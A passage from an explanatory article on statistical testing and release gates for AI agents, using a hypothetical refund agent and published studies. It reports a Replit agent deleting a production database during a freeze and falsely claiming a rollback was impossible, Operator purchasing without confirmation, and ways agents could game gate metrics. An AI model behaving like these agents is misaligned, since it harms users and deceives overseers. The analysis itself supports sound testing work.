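| Fall from 90% to | Trials if the old rate is certain | Trials per version if both are estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 64 |
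| 80% | 100 | 214 |
| 85% | 360 | 745 |
| 88% | 2,100 | 4,200 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many trials. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues follows the same pattern. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the 500-task benchmark, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. A run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points reproduces both numbers, so the analysis appears to account for random variation between runs but not for variation due to the choice of tasks.

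The shop can lower these numbers by giving both versions the same tasks and counting only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails, as in the rewording test.

### A verdict of "inconclusive"

With 100 trials, many results are too close to the threshold to show whether the agent meets it. *AgentAssay* therefore calculates a 95% confidence interval for the success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive".

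If the threshold is 85% and an agent succeeds in 90% of its trials, the verdict depends on how many trials were run. With 45 successes in 50 trials, the interval is 79% to 96%, which is inconclusive. With 90 in 100, the interval is 83% to 94%, which is still inconclusive. With 180 in 200, the interval runs from just over 85% to 93%, so the agent passes.

Under this rule, if the shop requires a 90% success rate and runs 100 trials, a version passes with 96 or more successes and fails with 84 or fewer. Results from 85 to 95 are too close to the threshold and count as inconclusive. A team that uses the rule with a small suite should expect to send many decent versions to manual review. *AgentAssay* gives inconclusive results their own exit code, 2, so that the build system can show a warning instead of blocking the change.

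For comparisons with an older version, *AgentAssay* declares a regression only if the difference is both statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest fall the team cares about. The second condition weakens the test more than the paper acknowledges. If the true fall exactly equals that threshold, here 10 points, the observed fall will be smaller about half the time. With 214 trials per version, the gate would block such a candidate about 50% of the time, send it to manual review 40% of the time and pass it 10% of the time. The shop can get the 90% detection rate stated in the paper by dropping the second condition.

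### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

A test fixed at 100 trials runs all of them even if the first ten fail. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) instead compares two hypotheses after every trial and stops when the results so far are much more likely under one than the other.

The shop starts with a ratio of 1. After each trial, it multiplies the ratio by the probability of that result at an 80% success rate divided by its probability at 90%. A success multiplies the ratio by 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89, and a failure multiplies it by 0.20 / 0.10 = 2. One failure therefore offsets nearly six successes.

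The accepted error rates set the stopping points. The test reports a regression when the ratio reaches 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and no regression when the ratio drops to 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105. Between these limits, the test runs another trial.

| Results so far | Ratio | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 successes | 0.095 | Stops, no regression |
| 31 successes, 2 failures | 0.104 | Stops, no regression |
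| 10 successes, 3 failures | 2.5 | Continues |
| 10 successes, 6 failures | 20 | Stops, regression |
| 5 failures | 32 | Stops, regression |

By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 trials on average, roughly half the fixed number, whether the agent is still at 90% or has fallen to 80%. (*AgentAssay* gives 34 for the second case, but its own formula yields 54.) An agent near 85% takes about 80 trials on average, because its results don't fit either rate well.

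Some tests will run much longer than average, so teams usually cap the number of trials. *AgentAssay* recommends 30 trials for routine checks, as enough to detect drops of 15 points or more. That cap is too low when testing for a 10-point drop, because an agent that still succeeds 90% of the time would be cleared within 30 trials only about 27% of the time.

The order of the tasks also matters, because a test that always starts with the shop's simplest refunds may stop after 20 of them without trying anything harder. Drawing tasks at random removes this bias, but a test that stops after 20 of the 100 tasks still has about a 10% chance of missing all ten gift-card tasks. Sequential testing therefore takes fewer trials to check the average, but it is not a good way to find out which kinds of request the agent no longer handles correctly.

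### What AgentAssay saved

*AgentAssay*, published in March 2026, argues that ordinary testing costs too much. It estimates that each check would cost $25,000 to $75,000, based on 50 scenarios with 100 trials each at $5 to $15 a trial.

The total is so large partly because each scenario gets its own verdict. If the shop only wants to know whether its average success rate has fallen, it can spread 214 trials per version over the whole suite. The price per trial matters just as much. Another example in the paper puts a customer-support trial at $0.15, which would reduce the cost of the same 5,000 trials to $750. The total would be higher under the paper's own formula, which gives about 190 trials per scenario for a 10-point fall, rather than the 100 stated in the text.

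The paper's experiments were much cheaper than either estimate. Its 7,605 trials, across five models and three scenarios, cost $227, or about 3 cents each. In the main set of experiments, the models averaged between 106 and 561 tokens per trial. The *τ-bench* trials run by Cao and colleagues used at least 67,000 tokens per trial, so the paper's tasks were much simpler than a refund conversation.

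Sequential testing cut the number of trials by 78%, from 100 to 22. But every trial passed, so the test always stopped as early as it could. For an agent that fails one time in ten, it would cut the number by about half. The experiment also didn't include a drop in the success rate, so it couldn't measure how often the method detects one.

*AgentAssay* tries to get more information from each trial by examining the agent's trajectory. It reduces each trajectory to 14 numbers describing features including the mix of tools, number of steps, output length, errors and cost. Hotelling's T², a statistical test that extends the t-test to several measurements, then checks whether the two versions' averages differ by more than chance would explain. This method detected changes in 86% of comparisons, while tests of the pass rate detected none.

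But the pass rate had not fallen. A gate based on this signal would have blocked the release in 86% of these comparisons, although every trial had passed. The test detects that behaviour has changed, but not whether the change is for the worse. For example, a candidate that reads the refund policy once instead of twice would look different, even though it would save money.

A change in behaviour can be a large improvement. When Bjarnason and colleagues raised the temperature of one coding agent from 0 to 1, its success rate rose from 20.4% to 31.4%. They also found that identical agents often diverge within the first few percent of a trajectory, so comparing one old trajectory with one new one is of little use. Averaging over many trajectories avoids that problem, but as with path consistency, a large shift in the average is only a reason to read some of the trajectories.

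*AgentAssay* also reports a 100% saving from analysing existing trajectories. This works for checking old records against a new rule. As *AgentAssay* acknowledges, it can't replace a test of a new version, which has no records yet. If the test conditions haven't changed, the shop can reuse the old version's trials, which halves the number it has to run.

### When the hardware changes the score

More trials reduce sampling error, but they don't correct for anything that affects every trial in a run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six limits on computing resources. At the strictest setting, the system killed a task the moment it exceeded the resources that the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, recommends for it. With no limit, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than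 at the strictest setting.

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended resources, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points because agents could now use methods that needed more memory.

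In one task, fitting a statistical model, some LLMs start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, they run out before writing any code. Other LLMs write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory, so the limit can determine which LLM appears better. The effect was smaller on 227 SWE-bench problems, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

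A refund agent needs little memory, so time limits probably matter more to the shop than memory limits. Anthropic says time limits can affect scores but did not measure by how much. It has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, possibly because busy servers respond more slowly. Rabanser and colleagues stopped each airline trial after five minutes. GPT-5's retail trials took about two minutes on average in tests by Cao and colleagues, so most would finish within five minutes. A candidate that reasons for twice as long would time out more often. The shop should test with the same time limit it uses in production and count timeouts separately from wrong refunds.

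Suppose the shop tested the old version last month on larger machines and tests the candidate today on smaller ones. With 214 trials each, a gap of about 5.6 points is enough to raise an alarm. If the smaller machines lower the candidate's score by 6 points, the gate will flag it more than half the time even though it is as good as the old version, and running more trials will make the false alarm more likely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly points out that a significance test can correctly describe two single runs without showing that the two systems differ. The shop can avoid most of this problem by alternating trials of the two versions on the same machines. Anthropic also suggests spreading runs over several days.

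### The price of each method

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the project whose software Rabanser and colleagues used, ran 21,730 trials in coding, web navigation, science and customer service for about $40,000, or about $1.84 per trial. The shop can use that figure as a rough estimate until it has measured its own cost.

The full Princeton protocol needs at least 12 trials per task. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times unchanged and used five rewordings. They also ran it with injected faults and with changed interfaces but don't say how many times, so the count assumes one trial of each. Measuring confidence adds a short question at the end of a trial, and measuring safety adds calls to an LLM judge, but neither requires new trials. The true number may be higher, because Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, mentions more than 500 benchmark runs for 14 models,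 or about 18 per model on each of the two benchmarks.

The table compares the cost for the shop's 100 tasks at this price and at the $0.15 from *AgentAssay*'s customer-support example.

| What the shop runs | Trials | At $1.84 each | At $0.15 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test for a 10-point fall, old rate certain | about 54 | $99 | $8 |
| Every task once | 100 | $184 | $15 |
| Test for a failure rate below 1% | 300 | $552 | $45 |
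| Both versions, to detect a 10-point fall | 428 | $788 | $64 |
| Princeton protocol, one version | at least 1,200 | $2,208 | $180 |
| A separate verdict on every task, 100 trials each | 10,000 | $18,400 | $1,500 |

The 300 trials have to come from different tasks, so the shop would also have to pay someone to write 200 more tasks. The shop's single-trial suite takes 26 minutes to run. At the same pace, the Princeton protocol would take more than five hours, which is probably too long for a developer to wait after changing a prompt.

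A test is worth its price if it prevents larger losses on average. If each wrong refund costs $30, a shop with 1,000 requests a day loses an extra $3,000 a day when the agent's success rate falls from 90% to 80%. A $788 test that catches nine out of ten such falls would pay for itself even if only one candidate in three had the fault and the shop would otherwise have noticed it after a day.

A smaller drop, from 90% to 88%, costs the shop $600 a day, but detecting it takes about 8,400 trials across the two versions. At $1.84 per trial, that comes to about $15,400, as much as the shop would lose in 26 days. At $0.15 per trial, it comes to about $1,260, or two days of losses. The shop should therefore work out its own cost per trial before deciding how small a regression its release gate has to detect.

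## Combining measurements into a release decision

By this point the shop may have a dozen scores for each candidate, and some will have improved while others got worse. To decide whether to release a candidate or hold it, the shop can set one threshold on accuracy, combine several scores into a weighted average, or set a separate minimum for each score.

### One threshold, an average or separate minimums

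Suppose the shop has two new candidates, C and D.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Average of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 92% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| D | 91% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Agents C and D both qualify for release if the rule requires at least 90% accuracy, and also if it requires an average score of at least 0.85. Only D qualifies if every score must be at least 0.80. C keeps 60% of its accuracy when conditions change, so it would then handle about 55% of requests correctly.

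The average in the table is Princeton's overall reliability score:

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Rabanser and colleagues weight the measures equally by default in their combined score, and they advise teams to look at the individual measures too. The score leaves out accuracy, so a team that uses it needs a separate threshold for accuracy.

It also leaves out safety, because violations are rare and an average would hide them. If safety were a fourth equal part, an agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of tasks would score only 0.0025 lower than one that never did. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard limit. Taken literally, that rule is too strict, because an equally safe new version will look slightly worse than the old one by chance in up to half of all comparisons. The shop could allow a small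 margin, or set an absolute limit on a specific event such as paying a stranger.

A weighted average lets a team make the score reflect its priorities. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) combines six measures, with weights that vary by situation. For a team that puts risk first, policy compliance counts for 25% of the score and cost for 10%. For a team that puts speed first, response time counts for 30% and policy compliance for 15%. With the speed-first weights, an application that broke policy every time but was otherwise perfect would score 0.85. Maiorano therefore also uses a hard gate that fails any run with a policy violation, whatever its score. When he removed key safety instructions from the prompt of a system that sorts support tickets, the share of tickets handled within policy fell by more than 90 percentage points, and the gate rejected the change.

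Missing results are another problem for averages. Maiorano's score drops any measure without a result and averages the rest. Suppose an application scores 0.3 for keeping to its sources, which has a weight of 20%, and 0.9 on everything else. Its overall score is 0.78. If the test for keeping to sources crashes, the overall score rises to 0.90. The software lists the missing measure beside the score, but a gate that checks only the score could release the application because a test failed to run.

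An average is reasonable when the business would accept a loss on one measure in return for a gain on another. The shop might pay two cents more per request for replies that arrive ten seconds sooner, but faster replies wouldn't make up for payments to strangers. Even where trade-offs are acceptable, agreeing on the weights is hard. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, write from experience at Spotify that a good combined score usually takes long research and strong agreement within the company. They add that staff can struggle to understand a result based on a complicated formula.

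### How errors add up across checks

Princeton's study defines 12 measures. Suppose the shop sets a minimum for each, and each check wrongly fails a good version 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a good version has a 0.95¹² ≈ 54% chance of passing all 12 checks, so the shop would hold back 46% of good versions.

Errors from the same trials usually overlap, so the real chance of rejecting a good version is probably lower, though it can't be below 5%. If the errors were independent, reducing that chance to 5% would require each check to wrongly fail a good version at most 0.43% of the time. A test like the shop's comparison of two success rates would then need about 1.8 times as many trials to keep the chance of missing a bad version at 10%.

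Adding checks doesn't raise the risk of releasing a bad version. Suppose D's robustness is really below the minimum, and the robustness check passes such a version at most 5% of the time. D must pass that check and the other 11 to be released, so its chance of release is at most 5%, however many checks the shop adds. Schultzberg and colleagues prove this for guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a stated margin.

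The result depends on each check requiring evidence that its measure is acceptable. Many gates instead block a version only if the test shows a statistically significant decline. Such a gate becomes easier to pass as the test gets smaller, because small tests rarely produce significant results.

Requiring evidence can also lead the shop to reject a good version. Researchers often design a test so that a good version has an 80% chance of passing. If the shop used 12 independent tests of this kind, a good version would pass them all only 7% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore adjust each test's chance of failing a good version for the number of tests. For a good version to have an 80% chance of passing all 12, it would need a 98% chance of passing each one.

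A rule that requires improvement on at least one of several measures has the opposite problem. With five measures and a 5% chance of a false improvement on each, a version with no real improvements would appear better on at least one measure 23% of the time. To correct for this, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the 5% by the number of measures.

The shop can limit all these problems by letting only a few checks block a release. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a gate that an IT consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. A failed check can block the release, send it to a person for review, or only appear in the report. Some failures, such as exposing personal data, always block the release, even if someone has set that check to report only. Checks that rely on an LLM judge start in review mode and can block a release only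 once the judge has agreed well enough with human labels. The gate never releases a version with missing results.

To compare a new version with the old one, AGO estimates the probability that the new version is more than 3 points worse. In its stricter setting, it blocks the release if this probability is at least 80% and flags it for review if the probability is at least 40% but below 80%. Zeloni and colleagues used simulations to compare this with a simpler rule, which releases a version unless its observed pass rate is more than 3 points lower than the old version's. The table gives the results with 100 test cases per version.

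| True change in pass rate | Simple rule releases | AGO releases | AGO asks for review | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 38.4% | 29.9% | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| None | 76.6% | 70.0% | 25.2% | 4.8% |
| 5 points better | 97.7% | 95.9% | 4.0% | 0.1% |

AGO releases fewer bad versions than the simple rule but also holds more harmless ones. If the simple rule allowed a drop of only 2 points, I calculate roughly that it would release about 31%, 70% and 96% of the three kinds of version, almost exactly as AGO does. AGO's extra statistics are useful mainly for deciding which doubtful versions to block and which to show to a person, and they don't remove the need for more trials.

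*AgentDevel* (2026) bases the release decision on which tasks changed between pass and fail, and leaves the thresholds to the team. This exposes regressions that a higher total score would hide. Some of the changes will be due to chance, so the team should rerun the affected tasks before counting them.

### Maiorano's five-measure gate

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, March 2026) reports how a gate with separate minimums worked over four weeks on a marketing assistant made up of eight cooperating agents. The assistant was still in internal testing. Maiorano ran the gate 38 times over more than 20 internal releases, with 13 to 133 test cases per run.

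| Measure | Required to promote | Rollback line | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | at least 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Research conversations that kept their context | at least 90% | 63% | 100% |
| 95th-percentile response time | under 15 seconds | not defined | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Evidence coverage (answers that cite sources where needed) | at least 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

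The gate promotes a version if it meets all five requirements. It rolls the version back if any measure is below 70% of its minimum; the table lists the resulting thresholds. Otherwise, the gate holds the version and an engineer decides what to do.

Maiorano set the thresholds from earlier internal tests. Task success had usually been 92–95%, so a minimum of 80% left room for harder tests. Staff tended to abandon the assistant when a response took more than 15 seconds. The limit for context is strict because users notice when an assistant forgets what they said, and recovering from that in the same conversation is hard.

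The published pseudocode mistakenly treats higher values as better for every measure, including response time, so a team that copies it should correct this. As written, the pseudocode would roll back any version with a response time under 10.5 seconds. The reported decisions don't follow this rule, so the mistake is probably only in the paper.

The gate promoted 36 of the 38 runs, rolled back two and held none. Both rejected builds had 100% task success, but their evidence coverage was 50%. A threshold on task success alone would have released them. A threshold on the average of their four percentage scores might have released them too, because that average was 87%.

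This example shows what separate minimums can catch, but it is weak evidence that the gate works in general. It comes from one product. The two rejections were the first two runs, and they may well have had the same cause, since evidence coverage rose to 100% in the third run on a suite of the same size. The other four measures never missed their thresholds, so they remain untested in this record.

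Maiorano also checked how the gate would have decided without each measure. Without evidence coverage, it would have promoted both bad builds, while the full gate promoted no build with a severe failure. But he counted a build as having a severe failure only if the full gate had rolled it back, so the full gate couldn't have missed any. The report that no promoted build led to a later rollback has the same weakness, since the same gate made the later decisions. A better test would compare the gate's decisions with user complaints, or with the findings of people who didn't know those decisions.

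Maiorano asked two people and an LLM judge to assess 60 individual responses without seeing the gate's verdicts. The gate's checks had failed 20 of them and passed 40. The judge and the gate agreed on 63% of the responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.13, only slightly better than chance. The two people had kappas of 0.17 and 0.00 with the gate, and their kappa with each other was 0.36.

Maiorano argues that low agreement is to be expected, because 16 of the gate's 20 failures were slow responses and the judge saw only the text. But agreement is even lower without those 16. The judge accepted all four of the remaining failures, which involved problems such as sending a question to the wrong agent. It also rejected nine of the 40 responses that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features and answers that broke off. Four failures are too few to say much about what the gate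 wrongly rejects. The nine rejected responses are better evidence that the gate misses errors in what the assistant says, although the judge may have been wrong about some of them.

### The same product with simulated users

Maiorano's follow-up on the same product, *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (August 2026), reports 83 runs of an expanded version of the gate between February and May. The gate held 29 of them and rolled back none. Its rollback rule now applied only if the pass rate was below 60%. Under this rule, the gate would have held rather than rolled back two builds like those it rejected in the first study, with 100% task success and 50% evidence coverage.

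The new study also used language models to simulate users with a goal, such as comparing two options or fixing a problem. The assistant passed an average of 97% of cases on the gate's original kind of test, but it passed between 41% and 70% with simulated users. The decision rule promoted one of the 21 runs, held 13 and rolled back seven.

One kind of failure helps explain the difference. A user asked which option had the highest score and then asked the assistant to apply it. The assistant identified the right option but told the user to look in the settings instead of applying it. It would have passed a test of the first answer alone. This pattern appeared in 23% of scenarios where a user wanted to find something out and then act on it.

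An LLM judge graded these conversations, and Maiorano hadn't yet compared its grades with people's, so the exact pass rates are uncertain. The company used the simulated conversations only to inform a manual decision, and the original tests remained the automatic gate. The refund agent could likewise meet all five thresholds on single replies while customers still don't get their refunds, and no rule for combining those measures can make up for not measuring whether refunds arrive.

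### A protocol with six dimensions

*Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) proposes a broader set of minimums. A team writes tests that the current system fails, improves the system until it passes, and releases it only if it meets requirements in six areas. Liang rejects a single score because it can hide a bad tradeoff, such as a support assistant that gives more complete answers but leaks personal data.

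| Dimension | Typical requirement |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | Beats its target for task success, and no critical task does worse than before |
| Factual grounding | Approved sources support every high-risk claim |
| Safety and security | No critical failure in the release tests |
| Robustness | No statistically significant decline for protected groups of cases |
| Operation | Cost and response time within budget |
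| Business value | A business measure improves without a loss of safety or quality |

Maiorano's gate covers roughly the first three of these, plus response time. Liang adds robustness, cost and business results, and compares more of the measures with those of the previous version. These comparisons would help a shop whose current agent already scores well above any fixed minimum.

Two of the requirements would need changes before the shop could use them. The robustness rule gets easier to pass as the test gets smaller, so the shop should instead require evidence that any decline is smaller than, say, 5 points. The shop also can't measure complaints or customer satisfaction directly until customers have used the new version, so it would have to release that version to a small share of them before making the final decision.

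Liang also says that if a team releases a version that failed a requirement, it should record who approved the exception and what risk remains. The team should also record its reason for changing any threshold, since lowering a minimum can matter as much as changing the model.

The protocol is still a proposal. Liang illustrates it with an imagined assistant for questions about company policy and reports no trial on a real project. Liang leaves to future work a controlled comparison with two common practices, adjusting prompts informally and testing only at the end. Liang acknowledges that writing and maintaining the requirements takes a lot of staff time, and nobody has yet measured whether this work prevents enough failures to justify the time.

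### Autonomy and actions that can't be undone

None of these gates has a threshold that suits every agent. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a closed pilot into production. They say these levels should rise with the agent's autonomy, but they don't specify what the levels should be.

The shop can derive limits from its own losses. Suppose it will accept an average loss of 10 cents per request from each kind of failure. Then:

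highest acceptable failure rate = acceptable loss per request / loss per failure

The last column of the table assumes that a clerk approves every reply and refund before it goes out and catches nine in ten mistakes. It does not include the cost of the clerk's time.

| Failure | Loss | Limit if the agent works alone | Limit if a clerk approves its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misquotes the returns policy | $5 | 2% | 20% |
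| Pays a customer the wrong amount | $30 | 0.33% | 3.3% |
| Pays a stranger | $400 | 0.025% | 0.25% |

At a rate of 1%, misquotes are within their limit, but payments to strangers cost $4 per request, 40 times the accepted loss.

The loss per failure depends on whether the action can be undone. Suppose the shop holds each refund until the evening, and a check against the order records finds the wrong amounts in time. Each mistake then costs $3 in staff time to cancel the refund, rather than $30, so the failure-rate limit for an agent that works alone rises from 0.33% to 3.3%. The delay helps only if something detects the mistakes before the money is sent.

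Rabanser and colleagues give a similar example of two file-management agents, each with 80% accuracy. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to correct. The other has permanently deleted documents and overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. A company might reasonably prefer the first agent even if its accuracy were lower. Aviation regulators also take severity into account by sorting failures into four classes, from minor to catastrophic, and requiring the worst to be the rarest.

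For the most harmful actions, the acceptable failure rate may be too low to test. Showing that an agent pays strangers in fewer than 0.025% of cases would take about 12,000 different trials without a failure. The shop can't get that evidence from 100 tasks, so it should make the payment tool block such payments or require a clerk's approval. Testing is more useful for common, less harmful mistakes.

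The release decision can therefore differ for each type of action the agent takes. The shop might let a new version answer questions and issue store credit, which the shop can cancel, while a clerk continues to approve payments to cards. If the payment drafts she reviews contain few mistakes, the shop will have evidence from real customers for removing her approval step.

### Tuning an agent to its gate

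Once release depends on passing a gate, developers have a reason to improve whatever the gate measures, and this often improves the agent too. When Maiorano's tests with simulated users showed that 40% of replies were generic, he traced the problem to a hardcoded phrase and cut the share to 8%.

But an agent's score can also rise without the agent getting any better. Maiorano's evidence measure looks for a citation in the answer or a record of a source, and he acknowledges in his first paper that an agent could game it. An assistant that attached a link to every answer could score 100% even if none of the links supported its claims. Princeton's measures have similar weaknesses. For example, developers could raise outcome consistency by making the agent refuse every kind of refund that it sometimes gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues warn that improving the scores without fixing the underlying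 failures could create a false sense of security.

The shop can make its measures harder to game by pairing each one with another that the shortcut would make worse. If it counts citations, it should also check that the sources support the claims. A consistency measure also needs a minimum accuracy for each kind of order, so that an agent can't pass by refusing every gift-card customer.

An agent can also pass by chance if developers repeat the tests often enough. On May 12, 2026, Maiorano ran the simulated-user tests nine times. The first eight runs led to seven holds and one rollback. The ninth had a pass rate of 70%, exactly the required minimum, and led to the only promotion in the study. Maiorano attributes the overall improvement during those weeks to targeted fixes, and some of it surely came from them. But the average pass rate across the nine runs was 63%. If that had been the true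 rate throughout the day, the chance of at least one run reaching 70% would have been between a third and a half. A team that allows repeated attempts should confirm a narrow pass with a new run and record how many attempts came before it.

Changing the test can change the result, just as changing the agent can. Maiorano found that his impatient simulated users gave up in 52% of conversations, which he considered unrealistic, so he made them more patient. That may well have been right, but it made the gate easier to pass, because the gate requires a give-up rate of at most 30%. He also raised the limit on response time from 15 to 25 seconds as the set of questions grew. After any such change, the shop should rerun the old version with the changed test. Otherwise it can't tell whether the new version improved or the test got easier.

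Finally, an agent can become too closely fitted to the tasks themselves. Teams usually add each failure to the suite and then fix it, so the suite fills with problems the developers have already worked on. In his first paper, Maiorano argues that this didn't happen to his assistant, because its success rate fell slightly as the suite grew. The fall shows that the new questions were harder, but not whether the assistant would do as well on unseen questions similar to the old ones.

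Liang recommends keeping holdout sets of tasks that developers don't see and replacing them regularly. The shop could write 50 more refund tasks of the same kinds as its 100 and run them only on versions that are otherwise ready for release. If a version passes 95% of the familiar tasks and 80% of the hidden ones, the gap is larger than chance would usually produce, and the shop should trust the 80%. Once developers have read the hidden failures and fixed them, those tasks belong in the ordinary suite, and the shop has to write new hidden ones.

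## What each method would have caught in known production failures

An agent can pass every check and still work poorly for users. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, and each made it worse for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains what the company tested beforehand and what it found later by rerunning some checks. Judgements below that don't come from that report, about what a method would have caught, are inferences from how the method works.

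### Three changes to Claude Code

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | What the checks before release showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly worse results, much faster replies |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | No problem |
| Word limits in the prompt | April 16 | April 20 | No problem |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. In its tests, medium had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and five weeks later Anthropic went back to a higher setting.

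The input-output tests detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much it mattered. Requiring several correct answers in a row might have made the loss look larger, as it did in the exam by Kelly and colleagues. A programmer who gives Claude Code twenty requests in an afternoon is likely to notice a bigger decline than a single-trial score suggests.

No test before release can show how long users are willing to wait for a better answer. An A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the new version and the rest the old one, could have helped if the team had picked the right measure. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to change, but most users left it at medium. A team that measured only how many users changed the setting would have wrongly concluded that most were happy with it.

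The caching bug came from an attempt to save users money. Anthropic caches a session's recent input, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache no longer holds the session after an hour's break, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug made the software delete it again on every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also made later requests miss the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits sooner.

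This change passed human and automated code review, unit tests (of single functions), end-to-end tests (of the whole program) and use by Anthropic's staff. An ordinary test suite would have missed it too, because each trial starts in a fresh session and usually lasts much less than an hour. The reliability measures wouldn't have helped, since repeating or rewording a task only produces more fresh sessions.

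To find the bug, the suite needs a task with a break in the middle. For example, the kettle customer might write at noon, go to find her order number and come back at two. The test software can move the clock forward instead of waiting. The agent might still complete a short refund without its earlier reasoning, so the shop should also check the harness directly. An ordinary software test can confirm that the third request after the break still contains the reasoning from the first. It runs in seconds and doesn't need a language model.

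Even that test could have passed on the wrong build, because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. When it later gave its automated code reviewer the faulty change and the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. Better code review may therefore catch some faults that tests of an agent's behaviour miss.

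The new prompt told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no decline on the evaluations Anthropic had chosen. During its investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

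An input-output test therefore found this fault, but only after Anthropic added more tasks. According to InfoQ (2026), part of the problem was a suite too narrow to detect a 3% drop. When a team runs many evaluations, one will often show a small drop by chance, but a drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation. The shop's 100 tasks would have been unlikely to detect a drop this small. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,900 trials per version, at the error rates used earlier for the 10-point fall.

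Anthropic released the prompt together with Opus 4.7, which may also have made the loss harder to see. If a new model raises the score by 5 points and a new line in the prompt lowers it by 3, a gate that compares the whole candidate with the old version will show a gain of 2. The team has to run the same model with and without the line to see the 3-point loss.

The trajectories may also have contained warning signs. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but comparing the mix of actions in two versions could probably have detected such a shift.

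### A deleted database and a dozen eggs

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software platform Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission. The agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data, as Vanlightly notes.

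The same year, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen without asking him, and the AI Incident Database puts the bill at $31. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

Rabanser and colleagues argue that systematic testing could have identified both weaknesses before release. For Replit, they point to the harm score and to tests that reword the instruction not to delete the database. For Operator, they suggest checking compliance with the confirmation rule and looking for unexpected differences between runs. They tested neither product, so their argument is also an inference.

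They are probably right about Operator. A plain input-output test could ask only for a price and fail the trial if an order exists afterwards. But OpenAI's word "occasionally" suggests that one trial wouldn't be enough. If an agent skips the confirmation in 2% of trials, five trials have only a 10% chance of revealing it, and the team would need about 150 for a 95% chance. As with the identity check, path consistency would miss an agent that skipped the confirmation every time.

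The argument is weaker for Replit, because the harm score can rate only damage that occurs during the test. If an agent deletes a live database once in 1,000 sessions, 500 realistic trials have a 39% chance of including a deletion. Testing several wordings of the freeze instruction could raise that chance if some wordings make the agent more likely to ignore it.

If a deletion does occur during a trial, an ordinary check of the end state will also fail that trial. But a 90% accuracy threshold on 100 tasks allows ten failures, so the agent could still pass, whereas a separate limit on severe violations would block the release. The safest fix is to deny the agent permission to delete live data, which works even if no test reproduces the failure.

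The false claim about the rollback is a separate fault. To test for it, a team would have to damage a copy of a database and ask the agent what it can recover.

### Two cases from the second half of 2026

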